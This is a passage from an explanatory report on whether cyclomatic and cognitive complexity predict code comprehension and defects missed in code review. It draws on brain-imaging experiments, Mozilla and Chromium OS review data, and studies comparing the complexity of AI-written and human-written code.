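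Peitek and colleagues also examined 37 other metrics, including cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity correlated more strongly with brain activity than cyclomatic complexity did, but the correlation was small at most. Some simpler counts, such as the number of branches, had stronger correlations. But with so many metrics and only 16 programs, a few strong correlations will appear by chance, so the best performers need testing on new code. Cyclomatic complexity also ranged only from 3 to 8, and much higher values might have had an effect.

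Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2023), in *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, recorded the brain activity of 27 participants with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses sensors on the scalp, and tracked their gaze. The participants included students, researchers and professional programmers. They had up to ten minutes to understand each of three Java programs, and then explained what the program did and how it worked. The team scored the explanations from 0 to 6.

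| Program | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity of its functions | Average reading time | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the numbers within a range | 15 | 5 and 1 | 81 seconds | 5.45 |
| Multiplies two numbers digit by digit | 45 | 4, 7 and 1 | 504 seconds | 2.60 |
| Searches for objects in three-dimensional space | 43 | 22 | 457 seconds | 2.73 |

The metrics separate the easy program from the other two, but so does the number of lines. Based on cyclomatic complexity, the search program should be much harder than the multiplication program, yet participants explained both about equally well and reported about the same mental effort. Hao and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that once code is very hard for a reader, adding complexity doesn't make it feel harder. If so, a metric could separate easy code from hard code but be of little use for ranking the hard code.

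Cognitive complexity also ranked two individual functions in the opposite order from their mental load, as measured by EEG. The function that counts numbers within a range has a cognitive complexity of 5 and a measured load of 14.4, while one that converts text into digits for the multiplication has a complexity of 4 and a load of 25.5. Both complexity scores are low, so this could matter for the many ordinary patches whose scores differ by about a point.

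The EEG figures don't provide much independent evidence, however. Hao and colleagues calculated the load by adding up the brain signal over the time a person spent looking at the code. Across the programs, this load had a rank correlation of 0.99 with reading time, so it is largely another measure of time. The conversion function was also part of a harder program, and people may have returned to it while trying to understand the rest. All participants read the programs in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results too.

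### Whether readers make up for difficulty by taking longer

Cognitive complexity predicts reading time fairly well on average, but hardly predicts correct answers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for hard code by spending longer on it until they are satisfied that they understand it, so the difficulty affects their reading time rather than their answers. If reviewers do the same, complex patches will take longer to review, but reviewers won't necessarily miss more defects in them.

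In the bug-fixing experiment by Lavazza and colleagues, students compensated for difficulty by taking more time. Their times ranged from 9 to 77 minutes, but every correction was eventually right. They had ideal conditions for this, with three advantages that a reviewer usually lacks: they knew that each method contained a fault, they had no deadline, and they could run a test to find out whether they had finished.

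Weak correlations with correctness don't prove that readers compensate. Three questions about a method are a crude test of understanding, and if they are too easy, nearly everyone will get them right whatever the code is like. The small range of complexity in most of the experiments could also have hidden an effect.

One reply to the compensation argument is that reviewers often can't take as long as they need. Suppose a careful reviewer needs 3 minutes to understand one function and 12 to understand another. With no deadline, she takes that time and understands both. If she has only 5 minutes for each, she understands only the simpler one. Complexity would then predict her mistakes, whereas with no deadline it predicted only her reading time. This could well happen at companies like the one where pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

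The experiments with time limits give this reply some support. When Peitek and colleagues allowed only 60 seconds, three of their four main metrics correlated more strongly with correctness than with time, the opposite of the pattern in the meta-analysis. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, people used most of their ten minutes on the two harder programs and still understood them poorly. Some gave up, and one participant read the multiplication program seriously for about 220 seconds, then looked around the code with no consistent pattern until time ran out. The more proficient programmers persisted longer and earned better marks.

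But neither experiment compared the same task with and without a time limit, so the limits may not be the cause. A limit also weakens the correlation with time, because with a 60-second limit, programs that would take 70 and 200 seconds are both recorded as 60. And the reply doesn't necessarily support using cognitive complexity. In Peitek's experiment, size, vocabulary and data flow predicted mistakes under time pressure, but cyclomatic complexity didn't, so a team that accepted the argument might do just as well to rank patches by their number of lines.

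Reviewers under time pressure can still choose how to divide their time. If the reviewer in the example has 10 minutes, she could spend 1 minute on the simple function and 9 on the complex one. She might then miss a defect in the simple function that she would have caught with 2 more minutes. The correct ranking therefore depends on how much time reviewers give each patch compared with how much it needs, and none of these experiments measured that in code review.

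Compensation also requires readers to realise when they haven't understood something. The students in the fMRI experiment seem to have been good at this. Afterwards, they sorted the programs into piles by difficulty, and their sorting correlated with correctness at −0.77, much more strongly than any of the four main metrics did. People in the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues were less reliable. They said they had understood the method in about 69% of the evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they said so but then got at least two of the three questions wrong. By this standard, roughly three in ten claims to have understood a method were mistaken. The standard is a little strict, because someone can follow a method without knowing what an abbreviation in it stands for.

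This false confidence is probably closer than slow reading to what happens when a reviewer misses a defect, and the metrics barely predicted it. Only two of them had even a weak correlation with it, at about 0.1. Models that combined the metrics found only about half of the cases of false confidence. About 31% of the evaluations they flagged were such cases, compared with 20% of all evaluations.

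Scalabrino and colleagues later showed one of the most deceptive methods to five experienced developers. Three said they understood it. When asked to describe it precisely, one of the three realized he didn't know why it contained a loop. A reviewer who approves a patch without comment never has to describe the code, so nothing would prompt him to reread a loop he hadn't understood.

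## What the metrics predict about defects missed in review

Participants in a comprehension experiment know what they have to work out, but a reviewer usually doesn't know whether a patch contains a defect, let alone where it is. Even a reviewer who understands every function may therefore miss a defect. Few researchers have measured whether reviewers miss more defects in complex code, and two of the teams that did got opposite results.

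### How often reviews let bugs through

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires at least one reviewer to approve every patch. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 reviews of changes merged in 2013. In 54% of them, the reviewer approved a change that apparently introduced a bug. The share was almost the same in each of Mozilla's three largest modules.

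Kononenko and colleagues found the bugs with an algorithm called SZZ. It takes a change that fixed a bug, lists the lines the fix removed or replaced, and looks up which earlier change last touched each line. If that earlier change predates the bug report, SZZ marks it as bug-inducing. Suppose the online shop notices the faulty refunds, and a developer restores the words "and not order.refunded" to the condition. The fix replaces the line the refund patch wrote, so SZZ traces the bug to that patch.

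If the developer instead leaves the condition alone and adds a separate check above it, the repair removes no lines, so SZZ counts the refund patch as free of bugs. SZZ can also flag sound changes as bug-inducing. Mozilla's bug tracker holds feature requests as well as bugs, and Kononenko and colleagues treated every change as a fix. SZZ could therefore have labeled an earlier patch "bug-inducing" because a developer replaced a correct line in it to add a feature. When the team checked 429 of the algorithm's candidates by hand, 39 (9%) involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. Earlier researchers had put the share of bug-inducing changes at Mozilla at 30% and 42%, so 54% is a rough figure.

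Even a precise figure would be an escape probability rather than a miss probability, because it leaves out the defects that reviewers caught before approving a patch. Kononenko and colleagues found that larger patches, and patches that touched more files, were more likely to introduce bugs. Their data can't show whether reviewers missed a larger share of the defects in these patches or the patches contained more defects to begin with. They didn't examine complexity metrics.

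### Incorrect suggestions in complex code

One way around this problem is to give reviewers code that is known to be wrong. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. On platforms such as GitHub, a comment on a patch can include a revision of the code, which others can accept or reject with one click. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a revision of this kind. Some participants saw low-complexity code and others saw high-complexity code. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and a label attributed it to a human or an AI.

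Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The label had no statistically significant effect on their decisions, and the effect of complexity did not differ significantly between the two labels.

Accepting an incorrect revision means missing a defect, so this result is direct evidence about the chance of a miss. Because the researchers set the complexity themselves, the result can't be explained just by who wrote or reviewed the code.

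The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, or the metric, if any, used to define the two levels of complexity. As a rough estimate, if half of the participants judged an incorrect revision, and half of those saw complex code, each group had about 96 people. With acceptance rates of around 50%, a difference between the groups would have to be about 14 percentage points to be significant. If every participant judged an incorrect revision, 10 points would be enough. The threshold would also be lower if acceptance was very rare or very common. The difference that Singh and colleagues observed was therefore probably not tiny. By the same arithmetic, the label could have had an effect of several points that the experiment was too small to detect.

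It would also help to know how often reviewers accepted the correct revisions, because the chance of a missed defect would rise under either of two explanations. Singh and colleagues had predicted that reviewers under mental strain would rely on rules of thumb and accept whatever was suggested. If so, complexity should make people accept more correct revisions too, and asking reviewers to be stricter might fix the problem. But if complexity makes people worse at telling correct code from incorrect code, stricter reviewers would also reject more good revisions, and giving them more time would probably work better.

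The experiment had only two levels of complexity, which is its main limitation for ranking patches. It can show that the difference between simple and complex code matters, but not whether a score could usefully rank fifty ordinary patches. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) also note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that the participants judged individual revisions, whereas reviewers normally have to search a whole pull request.

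### Small and large patches

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested this search. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three patches to jEdit, a text editor none of them had worked on. The patches came from the real project, but the researchers added defects, bringing the total to 22. They set no time limit and asked participants to look only for defects that made the program behave wrongly. Everyone reviewed the small patch first, then the two large ones in random order.

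| | Small patch | Large patch A | Large patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity of the methods | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Review time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Share of all defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of delocalized defects found | 76% (of 1) | 35% (of 2) | 21% (of 3) |
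| Share of other defects found | 50% (of 2) | 35% (of 7) | 41% (of 7) |

Some defects are harder to spot than others, so the overall shares aren't a fair comparison. Baum and colleagues looked at one kind of defect, a call that passes two values in the wrong order, which appeared once in the small patch and twice in patch A. Reviewers found the one in the small patch 76% of the time, but found the two in patch A only 38% and 32% of the time. Twenty of the 50 reviewers found the defect in the small patch and missed the first one in patch A, while only one did the reverse.

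This counts against the idea that readers make up for difficulty by taking longer. The reviewers were free to spend more time on the large patches, and they did, but not nearly enough to give each line the same attention. The prizes may have discouraged them a little from taking longer, because Baum and colleagues held a lottery for three prizes of 200 euros that was open only to participants who found more defects per hour than the median. The reviewers in the results were probably still more motivated than an average team, since 42 of the 92 people who submitted the first review aren't included, mostly because they gave up during the large patches. On average, those who dropped out had also done worse on the small patch.

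The small patch always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the gap. Reviewers sped up, averaging 30 minutes on the first large patch and 21 on the second. But they missed the swaps in patch A about equally often whether it came second or third, so tiredness probably didn't matter much for that defect.

It is harder to say whether complexity contributed. Baum and colleagues treated size and complexity together because the two usually rise together, and Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension"*, warn that length may have confounded earlier results on comprehension metrics. The two large patches in the jEdit experiment are a partial exception to this pattern of size and complexity rising together. Patch A has twice as many lines as patch B, largely because it moves existing code, but patch B is more complex. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each.

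Complexity per line doesn't explain the results either. It was almost the same in the small patch (0.39) as in patch B (0.36), yet reviewers found a much larger share of the defects in the small patch. Three patches with different defects aren't enough to show which metric better predicts missed defects, but they give no reason to prefer complexity to a line count.

The experiment is more informative about which defects people overlook. The swapped values are a delocalized defect, which a reader can recognise only by combining information from separate places in the code. In the small patch, one file defines a method that moves a table column and takes the old position first and the new position second. Another file calls this method with the new position first, but each piece of code looks fine on its own.

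A reviewer has to keep one piece of code in mind while reading the other to find a defect like this. Baum and colleagues tested the working memory of 45 participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalized defects they found, and of −0.01 with the number of other defects. Some people with high scores still found few delocalized defects, and review time was a stronger predictor than working memory.

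Reviewers' success at finding delocalized defects also fell more steeply from the small patch to the large ones than their success at finding other defects, although the experiment had only six delocalized defects. Swapping two values in a call changes neither cyclomatic nor cognitive complexity, because the call contains no branch. A complex patch may still contain more delocalized defects if it is also large, since related pieces of code can be further apart, but a line count would reflect that equally well.

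### Security defects in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares caught and missed defects in real code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebooks. The reviews date from March 2011 to March 2019.

Paul and colleagues found defects that reviewers had caught by searching the review comments for 105 security-related words and reading the 1,337 most promising comments closely. In 516 reviews, a reviewer had pointed out a security defect and the patch's author had acknowledged it or changed the code. To find missed defects, they started with 239 security bugs that developers had fixed later. They used a version of the SZZ algorithm to trace these bugs to the changes that introduced them, checked the results by hand, and identified 374 reviews in which someone had approved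 the faulty change.

They then used logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to see which attributes of a review were associated with catching the defect. Each additional point of cyclomatic complexity in the file was associated with 12% higher odds of detection (odds ratio 1.12), other things being equal. A complexity ranking assumes the opposite, that reviewers are more likely to miss defects in more complex code.

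Complexity contributes little to the model. Deviance measures how badly a model fits the data and is zero for a perfect fit. All the factors together reduced it by 47.21%. Paul and colleagues first added the number of directories that the patch touched, which reduced the deviance by 16.16%. They added complexity ninth, and it reduced the deviance by 1.01%. A factor added late gets credit only for what the earlier ones haven't explained, so complexity might have looked more useful on its own. The complete model had a very high AUC of 0.914, but that reflects all the factors and gives almost no information about complexity.

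The estimate for complexity holds other factors equal, including the number of earlier changes to the file. Each earlier change multiplied the odds of detection by 0.97, so on these figures about four extra changes cancel out the gain from one extra point of complexity. Paul and colleagues left file length out of the model because it was so closely correlated with the number of changes. Complex files are usually long, and in Chromium OS long files had usually changed many times. A ranking by raw complexity score doesn't adjust for other factors, so reviewers could still miss the most defects in the files with the highest scores.

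The units of the score are also unclear. Paul and colleagues describe it only as the file's cyclomatic complexity, which could be the sum or the average of its functions' scores. An average seems more likely because totals for two files can easily differ by 50 points. With an odds ratio of 1.12 per point, that difference would make the odds of detection almost 300 times as high in one file as in the other.

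The type of defect made a much bigger difference:

| Type of security defect | Caught | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function, such as one that copies text without checking its length | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Faulty synchronization of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 | 11% |
| Race condition (the result depends on which parallel task runs first) | 73 | 10 | 12% |
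| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Poor handling of exceptional conditions | 58 | 22 | 28% |
| Access beyond the limits of a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 28% |
| Improper initialization | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Exposure of a resource to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Improper validation of input | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Incorrect type conversion | 1 | 16 | 94% |
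| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 | 95% |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| Data-processing errors | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines, and to miss those that require running the code or understanding more of it. For example, a call to a dangerous function is visible on its own line, but a reviewer may have to follow memory through several functions to notice that the program uses it after releasing it. This agrees with the jEdit experiment, in which reviewers had particular trouble with delocalized defects in the large patches.

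The percentages aren't true miss probabilities, however, because the caught and missed defects come from different sources. The number of caught defects depends on the search words, which included "race", "deadlock", "leak" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function in C) but not "validate" or "sanitize". Reviewers would naturally use the included words when discussing the types near the top of the table. But a reviewer who wrote "shouldn't we validate this first?" may have caught an input defect that the search didn't find. The real differences between types are probably smaller than the table shows, though the choice of words is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

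### Why the results point in opposite directions

Singh and colleagues found that complexity makes reviewers accept more incorrect code, but in Chromium OS, reviewers caught more of the known security defects in complex files. Both findings could be correct because the two teams measured the complexity of different things, studied different tasks, and selected defects differently.

The simplest difference between the studies is which code they scored. Paul and colleagues scored the whole file, and a patch may change one plain line in a very convoluted file. That line can be easy to review, as it was for the company whose patch changed a web address inside a method that scored 56. Participants in the experiment judged a revision to a short piece of code, so the measured complexity was much closer to that of the code they had to understand. If complex files in Chromium OS often received simple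 patches, the file's score would be a poor guide to how hard a patch was to review.

Reviewers may also be more careful with code that looks hard. A Chromium OS reviewer probably knows which files have caused trouble before, and can spend more time on them or ask a colleague to help. Reviewers could then miss fewer defects in complex code, even if the defects are harder to find, because they spend longer looking. Singh's participants had less opportunity to compensate. Each saw only one level of complexity, so nobody could shift time from a simple patch to a complex one.

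One result from Chromium OS suggests that reviewers' alertness affects whether they catch defects. The odds that reviewers caught a security defect were 4.55 times as high in bug fixes as in other patches, and Paul and colleagues think that reviewers are more cautious with bug fixes. Longer reviews also went with more detection, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Paul and colleagues measured the time until the patch was merged or abandoned, which includes the time the patch's author spent fixing any defect that reviewers caught.

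The jEdit experiment is a reason to doubt that reviewers always make up for difficulty by taking extra care. Its reviewers read the large patches much faster per line and missed more defects. But they were reviewing an unfamiliar program for a chance of a prize, with no colleagues to consult and no past trouble with particular files to draw on.

The tasks also differ. A reviewer given a suggested revision to one place in the code only has to judge whether it is right, while a reviewer doing an ordinary review also has to decide where to look. Ready-made feedback seems to influence that choice. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 professionals, reviewers who received an automated review concentrated on the places it pointed to and found no more high-severity issues than those who didn't. Complex code may make a suggestion harder to reject, but it may also draw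 the attention of a reviewer who is searching a patch without suggestions.

The Chromium OS result may not be due to complexity, because the model didn't include the type of defect, which could be a confounder. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of synchronization defects and 90% of input-validation defects, however complex the file is. If 80 of every 100 defects in complex files are synchronization defects and the other 20 are validation defects, reviewers miss 8 + 18 = 26 of them. If simple files have the opposite mix, reviewers miss 2 + 72 = 74. Detection would look much better in complex files, even though complexity doesn't affect detection of either type. This mix is plausible, because code that coordinates parallel tasks is often intricate and a missing input check can occur in very plain code, but Paul and colleagues don't report complexity by defect type.

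Also, the study can count a missed defect only if someone eventually found it. Suppose reviewers miss 50 of 100 defects in simple files and 50 of 100 in complex files. Testers and users later find 40 of the missed defects in the simple files but only 25 in the complex files, where defects are harder to track down. The odds of detection in review would then appear to be 1.6 times as high in complex files (50 caught to 25 missed) as in simple ones (50 to 40), even though reviewers did equally well in both. The bias could go in the opposite direction if security specialists concentrate on complex files and find more of the missed defects there.

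Singh's experiment avoids these problems because the researchers knew which revisions were incorrect and set the complexity themselves. It is therefore the better evidence on whether complexity itself leads reviewers to accept bad code, which it appears to do. The Chromium OS study is closer to the conditions in which a team would use a ranking, but an odds ratio of 1.12 from a model this open to confounding is weak evidence for reversing the ranking.

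If reviewers already take extra care with complex code, ranking patches by complexity would direct more attention to the patches that already get the most, possibly leaving less for simple patches with defects like the one in the refund patch. The Chromium OS reviews also all date from before AI agents were submitting patches in large numbers, and reviewers whose workload has since doubled may no longer have time to take that extra care with a difficult file.

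## How AI-written code differs in measured complexity and style

Most of the evidence on complexity, understanding and review comes from human-written code. It applies to AI-written patches only if a given metric score means roughly the same thing for both. Studies disagree about whether AI-written or human-written code is more complex, and the result varies with the model, programming language and task. In real patches by coding agents, the differences have mostly been small.

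### Functions written from a short description

For *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) collected 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from open-source projects, each with its short description. Three models wrote their own versions from the descriptions: GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT in April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

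| | Python: average lines | Python: average cyclomatic complexity | Python: functions with a security warning | Java: average lines | Java: average cyclomatic complexity | Java: functions with a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.7 | 3.97 | 5.6% | 13.4 | 3.48 | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9 | 2.47 | 8.0% | 8.4 | 2.35 | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.2 | 2.00 | 8.0% | 6.7 | 1.83 | 19.6% |
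| Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.5 | 1.84 | 5.7% | 6.1 | 1.90 | 6.1% |

The AI-written functions are simpler mainly because they are shorter. The human Python functions have about 0.23 decisions per line (counting decisions as cyclomatic complexity minus 1), and the AI-written ones have 0.19 to 0.21.

The set-up probably explains some of the brevity. The human functions came from working projects and handled special cases that a short description is unlikely to mention. The models also couldn't see the rest of the project. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions. An agent working inside a project can read the surrounding code, so its functions may be longer.

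Cotroneo and colleagues also describe AI-written code as more repetitive. The human Python functions contained 70,542 distinct tokens, compared with 60,199 to 63,265 for the models' functions. But the human functions contained about twice as much text, which would produce more distinct tokens even if the code were equally repetitive.

To compare defects, the team used static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Many of the defects these tools reported are matters of style or maintainability. In the human Java code, the most common warning was for high cyclomatic complexity (15,435 cases), and high cognitive complexity came third (13,065). The models' Java code more often contained unused inputs and leftover debugging messages. Human code looked worse partly because the analysis counts high complexity as a defect.

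The security warnings are more relevant to review. GPT-3.5's Python code triggered 13,419 warnings for command injection, compared with 2,243 for the human code. This flaw lets an attacker's input become part of a command that the operating system runs. A single line with no branches can contain it, so it needn't raise a complexity score. If a team had ranked all these functions by complexity, the AI-written ones would have tended to come below the human ones, even though they triggered more security warnings. The tools only match patterns, so some warnings will be false alarms.

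### Programming puzzles and textbook tasks

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, got a different result with 200 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Eleven models each wrote 32 programs per problem. In C and C++, the human solutions had an average cyclomatic complexity of 12.62. Ten models averaged lower, from 8.01 for GPT-4o-mini to 12.13 for DeepSeek-R1, while Gemma 3 averaged 18.64. In Python, the human average was 2.64 and every model averaged higher, from 4.16 for DeepSeek-V3 to 11.64 for Gemma 3.

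The human average in Python is suspiciously low. The C and C++ solutions were less than twice as long, but their complexity was almost five times as high. This may be because people often write short Python programs without functions, and some tools score only code inside functions. A model that put the same steps inside a function would then get a higher score for code that is no harder to read.

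In another experiment consistent with this, Xu and colleagues gave six models a correct human solution to revise. Qwen3-32B's average complexity in Python fell from 6.27, when it worked from the problem description alone, to 2.64. Its average Halstead volume, which measures size, fell only from 163 to 157, so the model wrote about as much code as before but arranged it differently. Average complexity also fell for four other models, but rose slightly for a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1.

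Even for one model and one language, the result can depend on the task. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) mention their earlier finding that ChatGPT's Java code was more complex than human-written solutions to the same tasks. In Cotroneo's data, ChatGPT's Java code was simpler than the human code. The human code had similar average cyclomatic complexity in both cases, at 3.2 to 3.5, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference. ChatGPT may have written more code for Paul, Zhu and Bayley's tasks, which came from textbooks and a question-and-answer site, because they were more self-contained.

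In the 2025 study, Paul, Zhu and Bayley looked for code smells, which are patterns that suggest code will be hard to maintain. They gave 1,000 Java tasks to four models released between 2021 and 2023: GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex and Falcon-7B. On average, the models' solutions had 63% more smells than the human ones, but incorrect indentation accounts for almost four-fifths of the increase. The models' solutions also had 70% more smells in a category called "excessive complexity", nearly all of which were lines that were too long. These differences affect how code looks on the screen, but cyclomatic and cognitive complexity don't measure them.

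### Patches by coding agents

Coding agents edit existing projects, so their patches are a better guide to what reviewers see. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 by people and five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It measured the structure of the lines added in 8,933 of these pull requests.

The deepest nesting in a typical patch was four levels for Claude Code and three for Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and people. Differences between these six groups explained only about 1% of the variation in nesting and in branches per line. The groups differed more in their use of comments. A typical patch by Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code included comments, while one by Codex, Devin or a person had none.

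Patch size matters more for a ranking. Claude Code's median patch changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people and 61 to 96 for the other agents. If a team ranked patches by the total complexity of their changed functions, Claude Code's would probably rank highest, largely because of their size. Developers choose which agent to use for each task, so the larger patches may reflect larger tasks.

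Kraishan's security results are the opposite of Cotroneo's. A search for eight types of weakness found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' patches and 4.6% of the human ones. Kraishan's study used newer models, real tasks and different search patterns, and it's hard to say which of these explains the reversal. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how 3,858 pull requests to Python projects changed the cyclomatic complexity of each file. About 85% of file changes left it the same, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Only 11 of about 22,300 raised it by ten points or more. Ranking by increase in complexity would therefore produce many ties.

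The agents repeated existing code more than people did. In one project, Huang and colleagues compared each patch's new functions with the project's existing ones. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the closest match averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Complexity scores don't measure duplication, so a new function can score as simple even if it duplicates an old one.

Two other studies suggest that AI tools make projects more complex over time. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) covers agents' pull requests that were merged or closed without discussion. For every agent except Copilot, these patches raised cyclomatic complexity more often than they lowered it. But new features usually add branches, so the same could be true of patches by people. According to *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), new SonarQube complexity warnings rose from 7.59 to 22.92 per month in projects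 that adopted Cursor. Development also sped up in the short term, so some of the new warnings may reflect more code.

The complexity metrics may also fail to measure whatever makes AI-written code harder to work with. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects and had four models rewrite them: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. They kept the versions that passed the existing tests. Each model then tried to make a further change, starting either from its own version or from the original human one. The models usually succeeded less often when they started from their own code, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

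Cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and other standard metrics generally didn't explain the failures. Subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted them better. The readers in this experiment were AI models, so people may not have the same trouble. Still, two versions of a function passed the same tests and differed in ways the metrics didn't capture.

### How style alone changes the score

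A programmer can change a function's score without changing what it does. The function that adds up overdue invoices, `overdue_total`, has a cognitive complexity of 7. Another programmer might move the inner check into a separate helper function:

```
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.sent:
            total += overdue_amount(invoice, today)
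    return total

def overdue_amount(invoice, today):
    if invoice.due < today and not invoice.paid:
        return invoice.amount
    return 0
```

The first function now scores 3 and the helper scores 2. The inner "if" no longer has a nesting penalty, because nesting restarts at zero in a new function. A third programmer might keep a single function and join the two "if"s with another "and".

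| Version | Cognitive complexity | Cyclomatic complexity | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| With a helper | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| With the "if"s joined | 4 | 5 | 6 |

All three versions calculate the same total. Adding the helper lowers the total cognitive complexity but raises the total cyclomatic complexity. If a team scores a patch by its most complex function, the helper reduces the cognitive score from 7 to 3.

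The score falls whether or not the split helps the reader. The helper may make the code easier to read, especially if its name is clear, but a reviewer checking that the shop counts only sent, overdue and unpaid invoices now has to read two functions. If the helper is in another file, a mismatch between the two functions becomes a delocalized defect, the kind that reviewers of the large jEdit patches often missed.

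The complexity of a model's code varies from one attempt to the next. Across 32 Python attempts at the same Codeforces problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs had a mean cyclomatic complexity of 9.4, with an average standard deviation of 4.7. Some of the programs probably used different algorithms, and some may have been wrong, so style isn't the only cause. Instructions can also affect the score. An agent told to stay below SonarQube's complexity limit can easily comply by splitting functions.

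### Applying a ranking based on human code

Suppose a team finds that reviewers missed more defects in its past human-written patches with high scores, and it wants to use the same scores for AI-written patches. This could fail in several ways if the AI-written patches have a different range of scores, or if different features of the code produce those scores.

A fixed complexity limit that selects a manageable number of human-written functions for a second review might select hardly any AI-written ones. In Cotroneo's data, PMD flagged about 6% of the human Java functions for high cognitive complexity, but this warning wasn't among the most common for any of the models. The team could instead select the top 6% of AI-written functions. If every AI-written function scored half as much as an equally difficult human one, the order among AI-written functions wouldn't change, but a single queue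 for both kinds of patch would rank an AI-written patch with a score of 5 below an equally difficult human patch with a score of 10.

If the complexity scores are also closer together, the ranking becomes less accurate. Suppose complexity has a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty in human-written patches. If the scores of AI-written patches are only half as spread out, but each point of complexity adds the same difficulty and everything else that affects difficulty varies as much as before, the correlation falls to about 0.28. Complexity then accounts for 8% of the variation in difficulty instead of 25%. Cotroneo's low averages suggest that the spread may have been narrower for those models, but the agents' patches in Huang's study don't differ obviously from human ones.

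More seriously, an extra point of complexity may affect reviewers differently in AI-written code than in human code. In human code, extra points might come from intricate business rules, and each might make a reviewer 2 percentage points more likely to miss a defect. If an agent's extra points come from routine checks, such as returning early when a list is empty, they might make almost no difference. Choosing a new complexity limit wouldn't help then, because the most complex AI-written patches would no longer be the ones where reviewers miss defects most often.

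The relation between complexity and code smells, for example, changes with the author. Paul, Zhu and Bayley grouped their tasks by the complexity of the human solution. Smells became more common as cyclomatic complexity increased, and the increase was faster for all four models than for people. The correlation between smells and cognitive complexity was 0.88 for human code and only 0.30 for ChatGPT's. Smells aren't missed defects, and these correlations compare averages for groups of tasks, so they are weak evidence about individual patches. They are still a reason to check the relation again for each new model.

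### Complexity and failing tests

Some evidence links complexity to errors in AI-written code. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics*, Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025) calculated 53 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's metrics, for models' solutions to programming tasks. They then used logistic regression to predict which solutions would pass the tests.

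Their best result was an accuracy of 92.1%, for GPT-4o on a set of 164 short Python tasks called HumanEval. But GPT-4o passed 89% of these tasks, so someone who predicted a pass every time would have been right almost as often. The other results need the same comparison:

| Tasks | Model | Accuracy of always predicting a pass | Best accuracy using the metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 89% | 92.1% |
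| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 71.4% |
| MBPP | GPT-4o | 68–70% | 74.0% |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 64.5% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 66.2% |
| LeetCode | GPT-4o | 91–92% | 89.7% |
| LeetCode | GPT-3.5 | 81% | 81.4% |
| LeetCode | Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 69.3% |

MBPP and LeetCode are two other collections of programming tasks. The metrics clearly helped in two of the nine cases, GPT-3.5 on HumanEval and Llama on MBPP. In the other seven, they made little difference or did slightly worse than always predicting a pass. The figures also slightly overstate how well the metrics did, because each is the best result from several ways of choosing the metrics.

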